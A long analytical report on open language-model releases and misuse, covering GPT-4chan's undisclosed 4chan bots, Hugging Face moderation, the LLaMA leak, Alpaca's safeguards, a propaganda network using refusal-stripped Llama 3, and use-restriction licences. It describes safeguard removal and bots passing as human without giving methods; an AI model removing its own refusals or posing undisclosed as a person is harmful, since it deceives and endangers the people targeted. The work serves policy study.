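Hate-speech detection was a more promising use. A classifier learns from examples, and a language model can write more of them than people have collected. ToxiGen had already used a model this way to build a large dataset for training and testing detectors. It focused on implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without obvious slurs, and on adversarial examples, which are meant to fool a classifier. Detectors need help with such text, which Facebook's filters had sometimes missed. GPT-4chan could produce subtle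 material. It turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example, but it also answered a harmless tweet with a single racial slur, which any word list would catch.

ToxiGen's developers also handled the release differently. They required people who wanted the data to state their intentions in a form, and they did not publish a model trained to write hate speech. Kurenkov names three other projects that generated hate speech to improve detectors, none of which published such a model.

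People can also misuse a dataset, by posting its sentences or fine-tuning a model on them, but the set of sentences is fixed, so a social network with a copy can block them all. A model, by contrast, keeps producing new sentences and can reply to the person it insults. The dataset is also more useful for detection research, because other teams can test their classifiers on the same examples and compare the results.

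ToxiGen gave reasons for thinking that the benefit outweighed the danger, so others could at least dispute them. Kurenkov looked through the text messages about GPT-4chan on Kilcher's Discord server and found no discussion of possible harms. He accepted that the model could have helped detection researchers and saved them some time. But none of the research uses that Kilcher or Delangue proposed required an unrestricted download, so those uses support gated access better than Kilcher's release.

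### A statement against the deployment

The Gradient reports that on 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Emily Dinan, whose framework Meta used for BlenderBot 3; Miles Brundage, who had worked on the staged release of GPT-2; and Antonis Papasavva, lead author of the 4chan dataset that Kilcher had used.

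The signatories accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but they condemned Kilcher for posting more than 30,000 hateful messages without disclosing that a bot wrote them. Joelle Pineau of Meta also signed, and the distinction helped her defend BlenderBot 3 in August. Its users knew they were talking to a bot and had agreed to the risk of offence, whereas /pol/ users had not given any consent.

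The signatories took no position on whether Kilcher should have published the weights. The bots had stopped by then, but copies of the weights were still in circulation. Liang and Reich regretted that AI researchers had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models, but the signatories did not propose a norm for releasing them.

### The rules a host can apply

Gorwa and Veale explain why hosts find models harder to moderate than posts. A model is partly content, because it can reproduce material from its training data, and partly a tool, whose effects depend on the user. Moderators can't judge a file of weights by reading it, as they can a post. One user defended GPT-4chan by arguing that a model is only a tool, like a knife. That comparison suits a general-purpose model such as GPT-J better than one fine-tuned on a single hateful forum, but hosts have to deal with both because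 an abuser can also start from a general-purpose model. Gorwa and Veale found that the main laws on platforms and on AI both left model hosts largely to regulate themselves.

Hugging Face announced a new content policy in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), a year after the dispute. It made consent the core value, both for what users see and for how others represent people's identities. The current version is dated 10 April 2025. The entry *Hugging Face Content Policy* in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, shows no change up to its last capture on 21 October 2026.

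Under this policy, Hugging Face can remove content or suspend an account. The clauses in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* cover content "promoting discrimination or hate speech", harassment, and the publication of private information without permission. The company can also act against new kinds of risk it has not listed, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. It would therefore have the clear authority to block GPT-4chan today that it lacked in 2022.

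It is less clear when the platform has to use that authority. Unlike a hateful post, which promotes hatred as it stands, model weights produce nothing until someone runs them. One clause does address what a model might generate. It requires uploaders to minimise the risk of child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, but does not mention hate speech or impersonation.

GitHub also hosts models. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* rule, moderators can consider how a developer has configured and marketed a project, so Kilcher's description of GPT-4chan as "the most horrible model on the internet" would count against it. But the purposes the rule bans are sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexual media of people without their consent. A bot that insults a minority without promoting violence, or one that imitates somebody's daughter, would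 have to fall under another rule.

Users can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. According to the company's help page, *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Strangers' public objections to GPT-4chan changed the company's decision within days, but public reporting is poorly suited to impersonation, because a woman who finds a model trained on her voice would have to draw attention to it to complain this way.

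### Uneven enforcement

Hugging Face has applied its rules on impersonation inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping. One of his reasons was that the company's terms forbid impersonation without consent. Models that imitated President Biden in much the same way stayed on the platform.

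Hugging Face has faced similar criticism over sexual images. In a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the writer cited WIRED's reporting that people had used tools on the platform to make such images of women and children, and questioned what the company was doing to protect them.

Models without refusals raise the same problem on a larger scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyberattacks. It left up the same uploader's other unrestricted models and several that other people had advertised for a similar purpose. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only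 that one.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* shows that the policy forbids content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face may have treated the uploader's description as evidence of what the model was for. If so, the rule is easy to evade, because an uploader can rewrite the description without changing the weights.

Stokel-Walker wrote about cyberattacks, but models without refusals matter for hate speech too. They will write abuse on request, so an abuser no longer needs a specialised model like GPT-4chan. The uploader does not have to mention hatred at all. The arguments have hardly changed since 2022. The developer of a tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied, much as Kilcher's critics had, that although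 determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, giving everyone finished models is different.

On 3 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which now hosts more than 3 million models. He promised that the platform would stay open to "every model builder" and said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he did not say whether Hugging Face would remove more models or fewer. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that the sale was still pending, so Hugging Face made the October decisions as an independent company.

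## LLaMA, 2023: access by application and the leak

In May 2022, Meta offered the largest version of OPT, a family of text-predicting models meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, only to people who applied for it. Shortly afterwards, Hugging Face decided that no access restriction could keep GPT-4chan among researchers. Meta continued to require applications, for the largest BlenderBot 3 in August and for every size of a new model, LLaMA, in February 2023. A week after Meta announced LLaMA, the model had leaked onto 4chan.

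### How Meta screened applicants for OPT-175B

Applicants for a gated model state who they are, where they work and what they want the model for, and they accept a licence. A reviewer checks their answers, and those who pass get a download link. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited applications from academics, industrial research laboratories, and people in government and civil society. The licence ruled out commercial use. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which eventually went up to 66 billion parameters.

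Three things moved an applicant up the queue, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022).

| What Meta looked for | What it helps to establish | Who is likely to lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Links to earlier publications | That the applicant does research | Students, independent programmers, content moderators |
| An email address from a university or industrial laboratory | Identity and affiliation | Charities, journalists, researchers without a post |
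| A detailed account of the planned research | Purpose | People who want to explore the model before settling on a question |

Staff also checked every form by hand for consistency and accuracy before sending a link. In twelve weeks, more than 4,500 people and institutions applied. At twenty minutes a form, checking 4,500 applications would take one person 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Meta approved 668 applicants in those twelve weeks, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. It did not say how many of the others it had rejected and how many were still waiting. Successful applicants then needed 16 data-centre graphics processors to run the model.

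The licence excluded companies that wanted to build a product, and the eligibility rules excluded hobbyists. Other applicants were eligible but had little that would give them priority. A charity that records online abuse of mosques, for example, counts as civil society and has good reason to study how a model writes such abuse, but it probably has no publications or academic email address. Meta's three criteria measured standing as a researcher, which is only loosely related to trustworthiness, since a professor with a grudge would also have publications and an academic address. None of the criteria concerned how the applicant would store the file.

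Safety tests gave some reason for caution. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) ran OPT-175B through Dinan and colleagues' 180-prompt tests, whose tools flagged 57 percent of its replies to unsafe prompts, compared with 25 percent for the original BlenderBot. They had applied no remedies because they wanted a faithful counterpart to GPT-3. But OPT-175B was also better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. It scored 0.81 against 0.67 on a combined measure of precision and recall when each model was given a few examples and could answer "racist", "sexist" or "neither". Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social-media text in the training data explained both results, though OpenAI's safety controls may have held GPT-3 back. The model's familiarity with abusive language was therefore a reason both to restrict the model and to share it, and some applicants wanted it for moderating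 online platforms.

It is harder to see what the gate achieved while the 66-billion-parameter version, trained on the same text, was free to download.

### A week from announcement to leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to the same kinds of applicant as for OPT, again under a non-commercial licence. The code was public, but unlike with OPT, Meta restricted access to even the smallest model. This made some sense because LLaMA matched or outperformed much larger models such as GPT-3 on benchmarks.

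Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that somebody uploaded a BitTorrent file for the weights to 4chan on 3 March. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, one person asked Meta on the company's GitHub page to add the torrent link to the project.

Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. If so, OPT-175B had gone ten months under restricted access without leaking. One likely reason is that hardly anyone could have run it at home, so few people had a motive to pirate it. By contrast, programmers soon shrank the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to about 3.5 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*,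 records that by 13 March it was running on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per word fragment, and on a phone at 26 seconds. A day later it ran on an older phone at one fragment a second.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which left open whether an approved researcher was to blame. The spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta asked GitHub to take down a copy, claiming that it infringed the company's rights, and that copy went offline. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. According to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would continue open research.

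GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, reported that 4chan users shared tutorials for installing LLaMA and that many said they had found ways round the features meant to stop xenophobic output. Their claim is hard to assess. LLaMA may have had few such features, since Meta had described it as a plain next-word predictor and had left toxic output as a problem for researchers to work on.

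### One copy is enough

A gate of this kind fails completely or not at all. If *n* recipients each have a probability *p* of passing the file on, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of the 668 recipients of OPT-175B had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 49 percent. To push that below 5 percent, reviewers would have to find recipients who each had less than a one-in-13,000 chance of leaking it. If five people at each recipient institution could reach the file, and each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 96 percent.

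Careful review makes each recipient less likely to leak the weights, but every deserving researcher who is approved adds another person who could. A leak therefore becomes more likely as the application process serves more researchers. After a leak, an applicant whom Meta rejected for good reason can download the same file as one it approved.

After the leak, the access restrictions still limited people who followed the rules. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. A small company that respected the licence could not use the model to build a hate-speech filter, while anyone who wanted to write hate speech with it could simply ignore the licence.

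### Alpaca

On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions somewhat like ChatGPT. The team included Percy Liang, who had circulated the statement against GPT-4chan's deployment in 2022.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 more like them for less than $500, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these in three hours for less than $100. Five students from the team compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and covered only single replies, and its judges had a stake in the result. Even so, Alpaca provided a way to fine-tune LLaMA for under $600, just after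 CyberScoop had written that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical skill.

The Alpaca team published its training recipe, the 52,000 examples and the code, and opened a demo. It held back the weights and asked Meta for guidance on releasing them. The weights were later released as a file of differences from LLaMA's, according to the European Open Source AI Index. If a weight is 0.52 in LLaMA and 0.55 in Alpaca, such a file contains only the 0.03, which is useless without the original. Formally, this limited Alpaca to people Meta had approved for LLaMA, but anyone who had downloaded LLaMA from the torrent could add the differences and reconstruct Alpaca.

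The demo had three safeguards. OpenAI's moderation service filtered out harmful content, a watermark made the text detectable with some probability, and the terms limited use to non-commercial purposes. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could bypass these safeguards once they had the weights or had trained their own model, and hoped mainly to set an example for other developers.

They justified publishing so much by arguing that, because the recipe was so simple, the data, code and weights would add little danger once it was out. That is probably right, but it means the whole decision depended on whether to publish the recipe. On that question, they could only weigh more bad actors with capable models against more academics working on defences, and they judged that the research benefits were greater.

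Within days the team closed the demo, citing the cost of hosting and "the inadequacies of our content filters". AI Business' *That Was Fast* points out that the dataset and fine-tuning code stayed available. Somebody who wanted Alpaca for abuse could no longer use the demo, but could still rebuild the model without the demo's filter or watermark.

### The misuse nobody had reported

About ten days after Meta's announcement, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute that questioned whether the leak would do the damage many experts feared. Models only slightly weaker, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for about as long. Yet they knew of no documented case apart from one research study. (Kilcher's bots, which ran on a fine-tuned GPT-J, would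 seem to belong on any such list.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious use was common but unreported, because so many other misuses had come to light. Students had cheated, a science-fiction magazine had been flooded with machine-written stories, and a university had sent out condolences written by a chatbot after a shooting. They also doubted that propagandists and spammers were held back by a lack of cheap text. Spammers struggle to find the few people who will fall for the trick, so some make their messages deliberately unconvincing in order that only likely victims will reply. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use remained conspicuously absent over the next few months.

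The obvious reply is that a well-run deception produces no report. The misuses on their list were easy to notice because the people responsible made little effort to hide them and an editor or a teacher was reading the result. A mother who sends money to someone posing as her daughter may never learn that she was cheated. If she does, she will report a fraud, and neither she nor the police can tell from the messages whether a model wrote them, let alone which one. If each such fraud had a one in a hundred chance of being traced to a model, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of a hundred frauds was traced.

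However, software that cannot judge a single message can often detect machine-written text in bulk. The argument therefore still holds for mass abuse, where a social network can look for patterns across thousands of posts, though fine-tuning had already defeated some detectors in GPT-2's day. Bulk detection does not help with a private conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation, more than cheap text, was probably the biggest threat from language models in fraud and disinformation, so their test was weakest where they saw the most danger.

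They had no settled view on whether companies should publish weights, but they wanted companies that host models to release audits of misuse, and social networks to measure how much machine-written falsehood they carry. The audits would not cover downloaded copies of LLaMA.

Jack Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that week that nobody knew everything these models could do and that each one in circulation was another gamble. A count of past misuse cannot settle that concern.

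### Evidence since then

A network of Russian propaganda sites is the best-documented case to date. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, describes more than 300 websites set up in 2025, mostly posing as local news outlets, and attributes them to an American in Moscow backed by Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future's analysts concluded that the network was probably rewriting news articles with versions of Meta's Llama 3 modified to remove refusals. The operator had said publicly that he used such a model, and had shown French television a script for running one on his own machines.

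Some of the sites impersonated real people and institutions. One posed as the broadcaster France Télévisions and reported that the French government had sold its stake in the national energy company to a Ukrainian minister. Another published an article under the name of a real Romanian journalist. These impersonations relied mostly on a copied name and a plausible web address. The model was used mainly to write filler that made invented newspapers look like established ones. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far only republished rewritten news.

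The case also bears on the argument over silence, because the analysts recognised the model partly from stray output left in the articles. One article ended with an assurance that its tone was "objective and factual", and another contained a note that the model's knowledge stopped in January 2023. Recorded Future thinks that removing the refusals may have made the model worse at following instructions, and so more likely to leave such traces. A more careful operator with a better model would have been harder to catch. The open weights made this operator independent of Western AI companies, any of which could have closed his account.

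Many released models can produce hate speech, but little actual use of them for that purpose has been traced. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that would produce harmful content, including hate speech, and 25 of these had more than a million downloads each. The count is broad and includes Mistral 7B, a general-purpose base model that was never trained to refuse requests. The study also found 52 applications built on these models on the web and 229 on GitHub, mostly for uncensored chat, erotic role-play and hacking. It found no hate campaigns, but because it was designed to study sexual content and cybercrime, this is weaker evidence that such campaigns are rare.

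*Uncensored Open-weight Models* covers a later period and reports similar findings. Of 1,643 GitHub applications that used such models, it classified 411 as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The other 1,232 could be used for good or bad ends. These counts don't measure how many people the applications have hurt.

Extremists are certainly interested in language models. *FuehrerLLM* (Small Wars Journal, June 2026) describes a project to build one that promotes Nazi ideology. The analyst Sarah Womer discovered the project at an early stage. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that several kinds of extremists use AI for propaganda and translation, but attributes the most sophisticated and scalable harm to cybercriminals. Some of the clearest cases of misuse involve closed models. The review *LLM Harms* (2025) cites a network of 1,140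 Twitter accounts that posted propaganda written by ChatGPT.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day scan of the internet found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models outside any company's monitoring. Nearly half were set up so that the model could operate other software. Outsiders can take over such machines, and a Reuters report on the study, carried by Carrier Management (2026), lists hate speech and harassment among the potential uses. An abuser who did this would not need a graphics card or an account with an AI company.

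Narayanan and Kapoor's count of almost zero is out of date, but the wave of hateful or impersonating text from open models that others predicted in 2023 has not been documented. For public campaigns, this lack of documented cases is some evidence that the wave did not happen, since platforms and security companies are looking for them. It is very weak evidence about private impersonation, because investigators trace an open model mostly when the operator makes a mistake or talks to a television crew.

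### Screening after LLaMA

Meta soon widened access. In July 2023 it opened Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers and relied on licence terms to forbid misuse. It is unclear how many developers of open-weight models still review applicants one by one before sending them the weights.

Screening is still used before release, as in Z.AI's vetting of security partners for GLM-5.3. With ten partners instead of Meta's 668, and the same one-in-a-thousand risk for each, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent. A leak would also only bring forward a release that the developer already intended.

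## Llama 2 and RAIL licences, 2022–2026: misuse banned in the terms

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it moved its restrictions from the application form to the licence. To get the weights, people now had to give their contact details and accept terms that ban impersonation and harassment, among many other things. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the multilingual model BLOOM, had attached similar bans to its model in May 2022 through a Responsible AI License, or RAIL.

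### Permission with conditions

A copyright owner can sue people who copy their work. A licence is a promise not to sue those who keep to certain conditions. Ordinary software licences set conditions on copying, such as keeping the author's name on every copy. A use-restricted licence also sets conditions on what people do with their copy. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* and BigScience's (2022) licence for BLOOM do this in similar ways.

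| | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use, copy, alter and share the model free of charge; companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask first | Use, copy, alter and share the model free of charge |
| Prohibited uses | In a separate acceptable use policy | In an attachment |
| Duty to pass the terms on | Give every recipient a copy of the agreement | Give every recipient a copy, and write the bans into any agreement with them |
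| After a breach | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | BigScience may restrict the misuse "remotely or otherwise" |

The BLOOM terms cover altered versions of the model and any other model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Anyone who shares an altered BLOOM must pass the bans on to the next user, who must do the same. If nine in ten people who share a model did this, the bans would still be in place after five handovers in only 59 percent of cases (0.9⁵), and anyone who got the model from a person who didn't might not have agreed to any terms.

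Both licences are hard to enforce after a breach, because neither developer can see or reach a downloaded copy. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it could do so only on a server it controlled, and the user promises only "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version.

### What the two texts say about impersonation and hate

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* groups its bans under headings such as breaking the law, endangering people and deceiving them. BLOOM's licence, the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (reproduced in full in ScanCode LicenseDB), has a single list of 13 prohibited uses.

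| Conduct | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a real person | Banned "without consent, authorization, or legal right" | Banned, with no exception for consent |
| Passing as human | Banned to represent output as human-generated | Banned to generate or spread text without clearly stating that a machine wrote it |
| Abuse | Banned to promote or take part in harassing, threatening or bullying individuals or groups | Banned to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" |
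| Discrimination | Banned in jobs, credit, housing and other essential goods and services | Banned in any use that discriminates on legally protected characteristics |
| Hate speech by name | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A swindler who uses Llama 2 or BLOOM to pose as a student and ask her parents for money plainly breaks the terms. The licences differ if the student herself wants a bot that answers messages in her style. Llama 2's terms allow it because she has consented, but BLOOM's may forbid it, depending on whether "impersonate" implies deceit, which the licence does not specify.

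BLOOM's licence forbids running a dating-app bot with an invented name and history unless the bot says that a machine writes its messages, even if it impersonates no particular person. Kilcher's 4chan bots would have broken this rule from their first post. Llama 2's terms forbid claiming that the output is human. The dating bot's owner could argue that it never made such a claim, but the terms' general ban on deceiving people would probably still apply.

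BLOOM's disclosure rule also covers harmless uses, such as an unlabelled birthday message drafted with the model. In BigScience's discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher called murawaki raised a more serious case. He works on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text so that censors don't notice them. The method fails if the text is labelled as machine-written, so he feared that the clause would threaten his whole field if it were widely adopted. BigScience thanked him and promised to discuss it.

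Hateful replies under a mosque's posts would count as harassment under both licences. An essay on a personal website that calls a religious minority vermin is harder to classify under Llama 2's terms, because it may not harass anyone in particular and doesn't concern jobs or housing, though it might count as promoting the abuse of a group. BLOOM's word "disparage" covers the essay more easily, but would also cover a rude restaurant review.

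### MIT, Apache 2.0 and the open-source objection

Microsoft used the MIT licence for DialoGPT. Like the similar Apache 2.0, it does not list forbidden uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that these have historically been the most popular software licences. Someone who fine-tunes DialoGPT to insult worshippers may break the law or a social network's rules, but does not break Microsoft's licence. BigScience had used Apache 2.0 for the resources it developed BLOOM with, and changed the terms only for the model.

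The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Llama 2's terms within days of the release. Its definition forbids licences that discriminate against people, groups or fields of endeavour. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will be good. The developers of the Linux operating system set no limits on its use, and it now runs in medical devices, aircraft and rockets. Even requiring users to obey the law is a problem, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

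This objection is persuasive against Llama 2's broader bans. The policy forbids uses related to controlled drugs that present a risk of death or injury, so a support group can't be sure it is allowed to build a chatbot that talks frankly about overdoses. The objection is much weaker against the ban on impersonating people without consent, because it is hard to think of a good use that the exception for "authorization, or legal right" would not already cover.

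The dispute is also partly about what counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative said it objected to Meta calling Llama open source, but did not question Meta's wish to limit competitors' use of the model. A year later, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it made the same complaint about Llama 3 and added that newer versions excluded people in the European Union.

### Many adopters, few who repeat the terms

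Use restrictions spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 model repositories on Hugging Face with a RAIL licence in September 2022, about 1 percent of those with any licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24 percent, and only Apache 2.0 was used by more repositories. Another 3,566 had the Llama 2 licence. Much of the growth came from image generators, because the makers of Stable Diffusion had chosen a RAIL licence and people published thousands of variants. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads.

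McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it, and existing open-source licences did not address that concern. One said the team had neither the expertise nor the resources to draft new terms. Without a ready-made licence like RAIL, small teams might have released their models with no restrictions or kept them private.

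Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tried to measure whether licence terms carry over when other people build on the models, which a count of licences doesn't show. Using data up to April 2025, they took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python programs that named them, and checked that the code actually ran the models. This gave them 136,375 repositories. They then compared each repository's licences with the model's, using a table of which licences conflict.

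Licences conflicted in 128,568 (35.5 percent) of 362,424 links between a model and an application with known licences. In 109,214 of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes RAIL and Llama, and the application had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4 percent of applications built on models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind.

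The 35.5 percent rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' table. A table based on the European Commission's licensing tool, which does not account for AI-specific terms, gave a rate of 3.2 percent. Their own rate would be 5.3 percent without the pairs that combine a machine-learning licence with a permissive one, so the result depends on whether those pairs are really violations.

Many programmers who release an application under an MIT licence may not be breaching the model's licence, because the MIT licence covers only their own code. If the program fetches Llama 2 from Meta's page when it starts, the user still has to accept Meta's terms there, and the programmer has arguably not distributed the model. Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code can have a different licence, but they expect the application to include the model's terms too. Their study is good evidence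 that programmers rarely repeat the restrictions, so someone who reads only the application's licence will usually not learn that impersonation is forbidden. The study does not measure how many people break the bans.

Altered copies of a model are a clearer test, because anyone who publishes a fine-tuned Llama 2 has distributed it and must pass on Meta's agreement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of models derived from them. Licences tended to change from restrictive ones, including the Llama, RAIL and Google Gemma licences, towards permissive ones. The study concludes that the pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

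### Would a court enforce the terms?

Developers have had little reason to fear legal action so far. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that most terms restricting the use of AI would be enforceable under US law (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024).

Their main reason is that copyright protects what a human author creates, and although a model's developer chooses the data and the method, nobody writes the weights. The weights are also functional, like the steps of a procedure, which copyright does not cover. If Meta has no copyright in the weights, people don't need its permission to copy them, and Meta can't enforce its conditions by threatening to withdraw that permission.

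Claiming copyright in something other than the weights would not help developers much. Most of the training data belongs to other people. The program that runs the model may well be copyrighted, but users can easily replace it, as DialoGPT's users did.

A contract might still bind people who clicked to accept the terms, but it would not bind someone who got the weights elsewhere, and Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that would in effect create a copyright where none exists. In May 2024 a federal judge in California rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company from collecting public posts, partly for this reason. Courts in other parts of the country have been friendlier to such contracts, but Llama 2's agreement sends disputes to California.

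Bans on misuse have a better chance in court than bans on competition. The judge in X's case said that state laws protecting privacy would be a different matter, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could support a ban on impersonating real people, because it protects against something other than copying. They expect courts to look harder at vague terms, which could make a ban that relies on a word like "disparage" harder to enforce.

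A licence's ban on fraud is easier to defend in court than its ban on hateful speech, but it adds less to existing law because fraud is already illegal. In the United States, the constitution prevents the government from banning much hateful speech, so a developer's terms could cover abuse that no statute does. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this advantage but would still rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

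It is also unclear who could sue. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagined that BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him online. He asked whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser for breaking the licence, and whether the company that improved the model had to. He found no clear answer in the text of the general-purpose RAIL licence. BLOOM's own licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, and more than a thousand researchers would probably struggle to agree to hire a lawyer.

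Henderson and Lemley, writing in December 2024, knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, even where the misuse was obvious. It is unclear whether any has done so since. Neither Meta nor BigScience is publicly known to have ended a licence over impersonation or hate speech, though Meta could do so in a private letter. Meta gave up on its takedown requests over the leaked LLaMA as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. San Francisco's city attorney relied on public law to sue websites that used open image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, and the models' developers took no part in the suit.

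A company can enforce its terms more easily when it runs the model itself, because it can ban a user's account without going to court. In January 2024 OpenAI cited its usage policies when it banned the account of a developer whose bot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The developer had built the bot for a group supporting Phillips's campaign.

### A registered firm and an anonymous harasser

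In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) wanted use-restricted licences that courts would enforce, but they also expected the licences to establish norms and complement legislation. McDuff and colleagues add that laws take years to write, and that a developer may know of a weakness that no general law would mention. For example, a translation model that makes many errors may be fine for song lyrics but dangerous for medical records.

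SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, publishes guides explaining licence terms to staff who want to use open models. Its guide to *llama 2* lists what they may do freely, such as fine-tune the model or sell services based on it, and what Meta's policy forbids. The forbidden uses include hate speech, which the policy never mentions by name, so the company has applied the terms more strictly than their wording requires. In its *BigScience RAIL Guide*, SK Telecom tells staff to apply BLOOM's restrictions to any model they derive from it, and to consult the company's open-source office before building a service.

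If a firm runs a customer-service bot on Llama 2 and a customer uses it to write abuse, the firm has a reason to keep logs and close the customer's account, because it has promised not to allow others to misuse the model. Meta's separate guide to responsible use may help, although New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) describes it as frustratingly vague and says that even well-meaning developers could struggle to follow it.

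Suppose a man with no company or public name wants to flood a mosque's posts with insults. He downloads an altered version of Llama from a stranger's page.

| What enforcement requires | The firm | The harasser |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the user agreed | A record of who accepted the terms | Possibly none, if the stranger left the terms out |
| Knowledge of the misuse | Complaints about a named product | A target or a network that can tell which model wrote the insults |
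| Someone to sue | A registered company | An unknown person, perhaps abroad |
| Something to lose | Its product, customers and reputation | A file he can download again |

Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of the policy, but the worshippers would first have to suspect that Llama wrote the insults. Even when a user is identified, Meta may be unable to stop them. Recorded Future named an American in Moscow whose fake news sites probably used Llama 3, and he seems very unlikely to delete the model if Meta ends his licence.

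A licence can also help a host justify removing a model. If somebody uploads a version of Llama 2 and advertises it for impersonating a politician, the host can cite Meta's terms without judging the politics. Hugging Face depends less on licence terms for this now that it has its own content policy.

The norm affects people who care about rules. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it. That feeling restrains careful users who might otherwise have built something reckless, but it also restrains safety researchers. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to remove its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. A scientist who wants to test how easily the refusals can be removed therefore has to break the licence, which a harasser can do without hesitation.

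### Licences since 2025

Meta has kept its restrictions. ScanCode LicenseDB lists the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, and Meta posts the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* on its developer site. In August 2026, Llama 4 was the newest Llama on that site, though the site also listed a newer model family called Muse.

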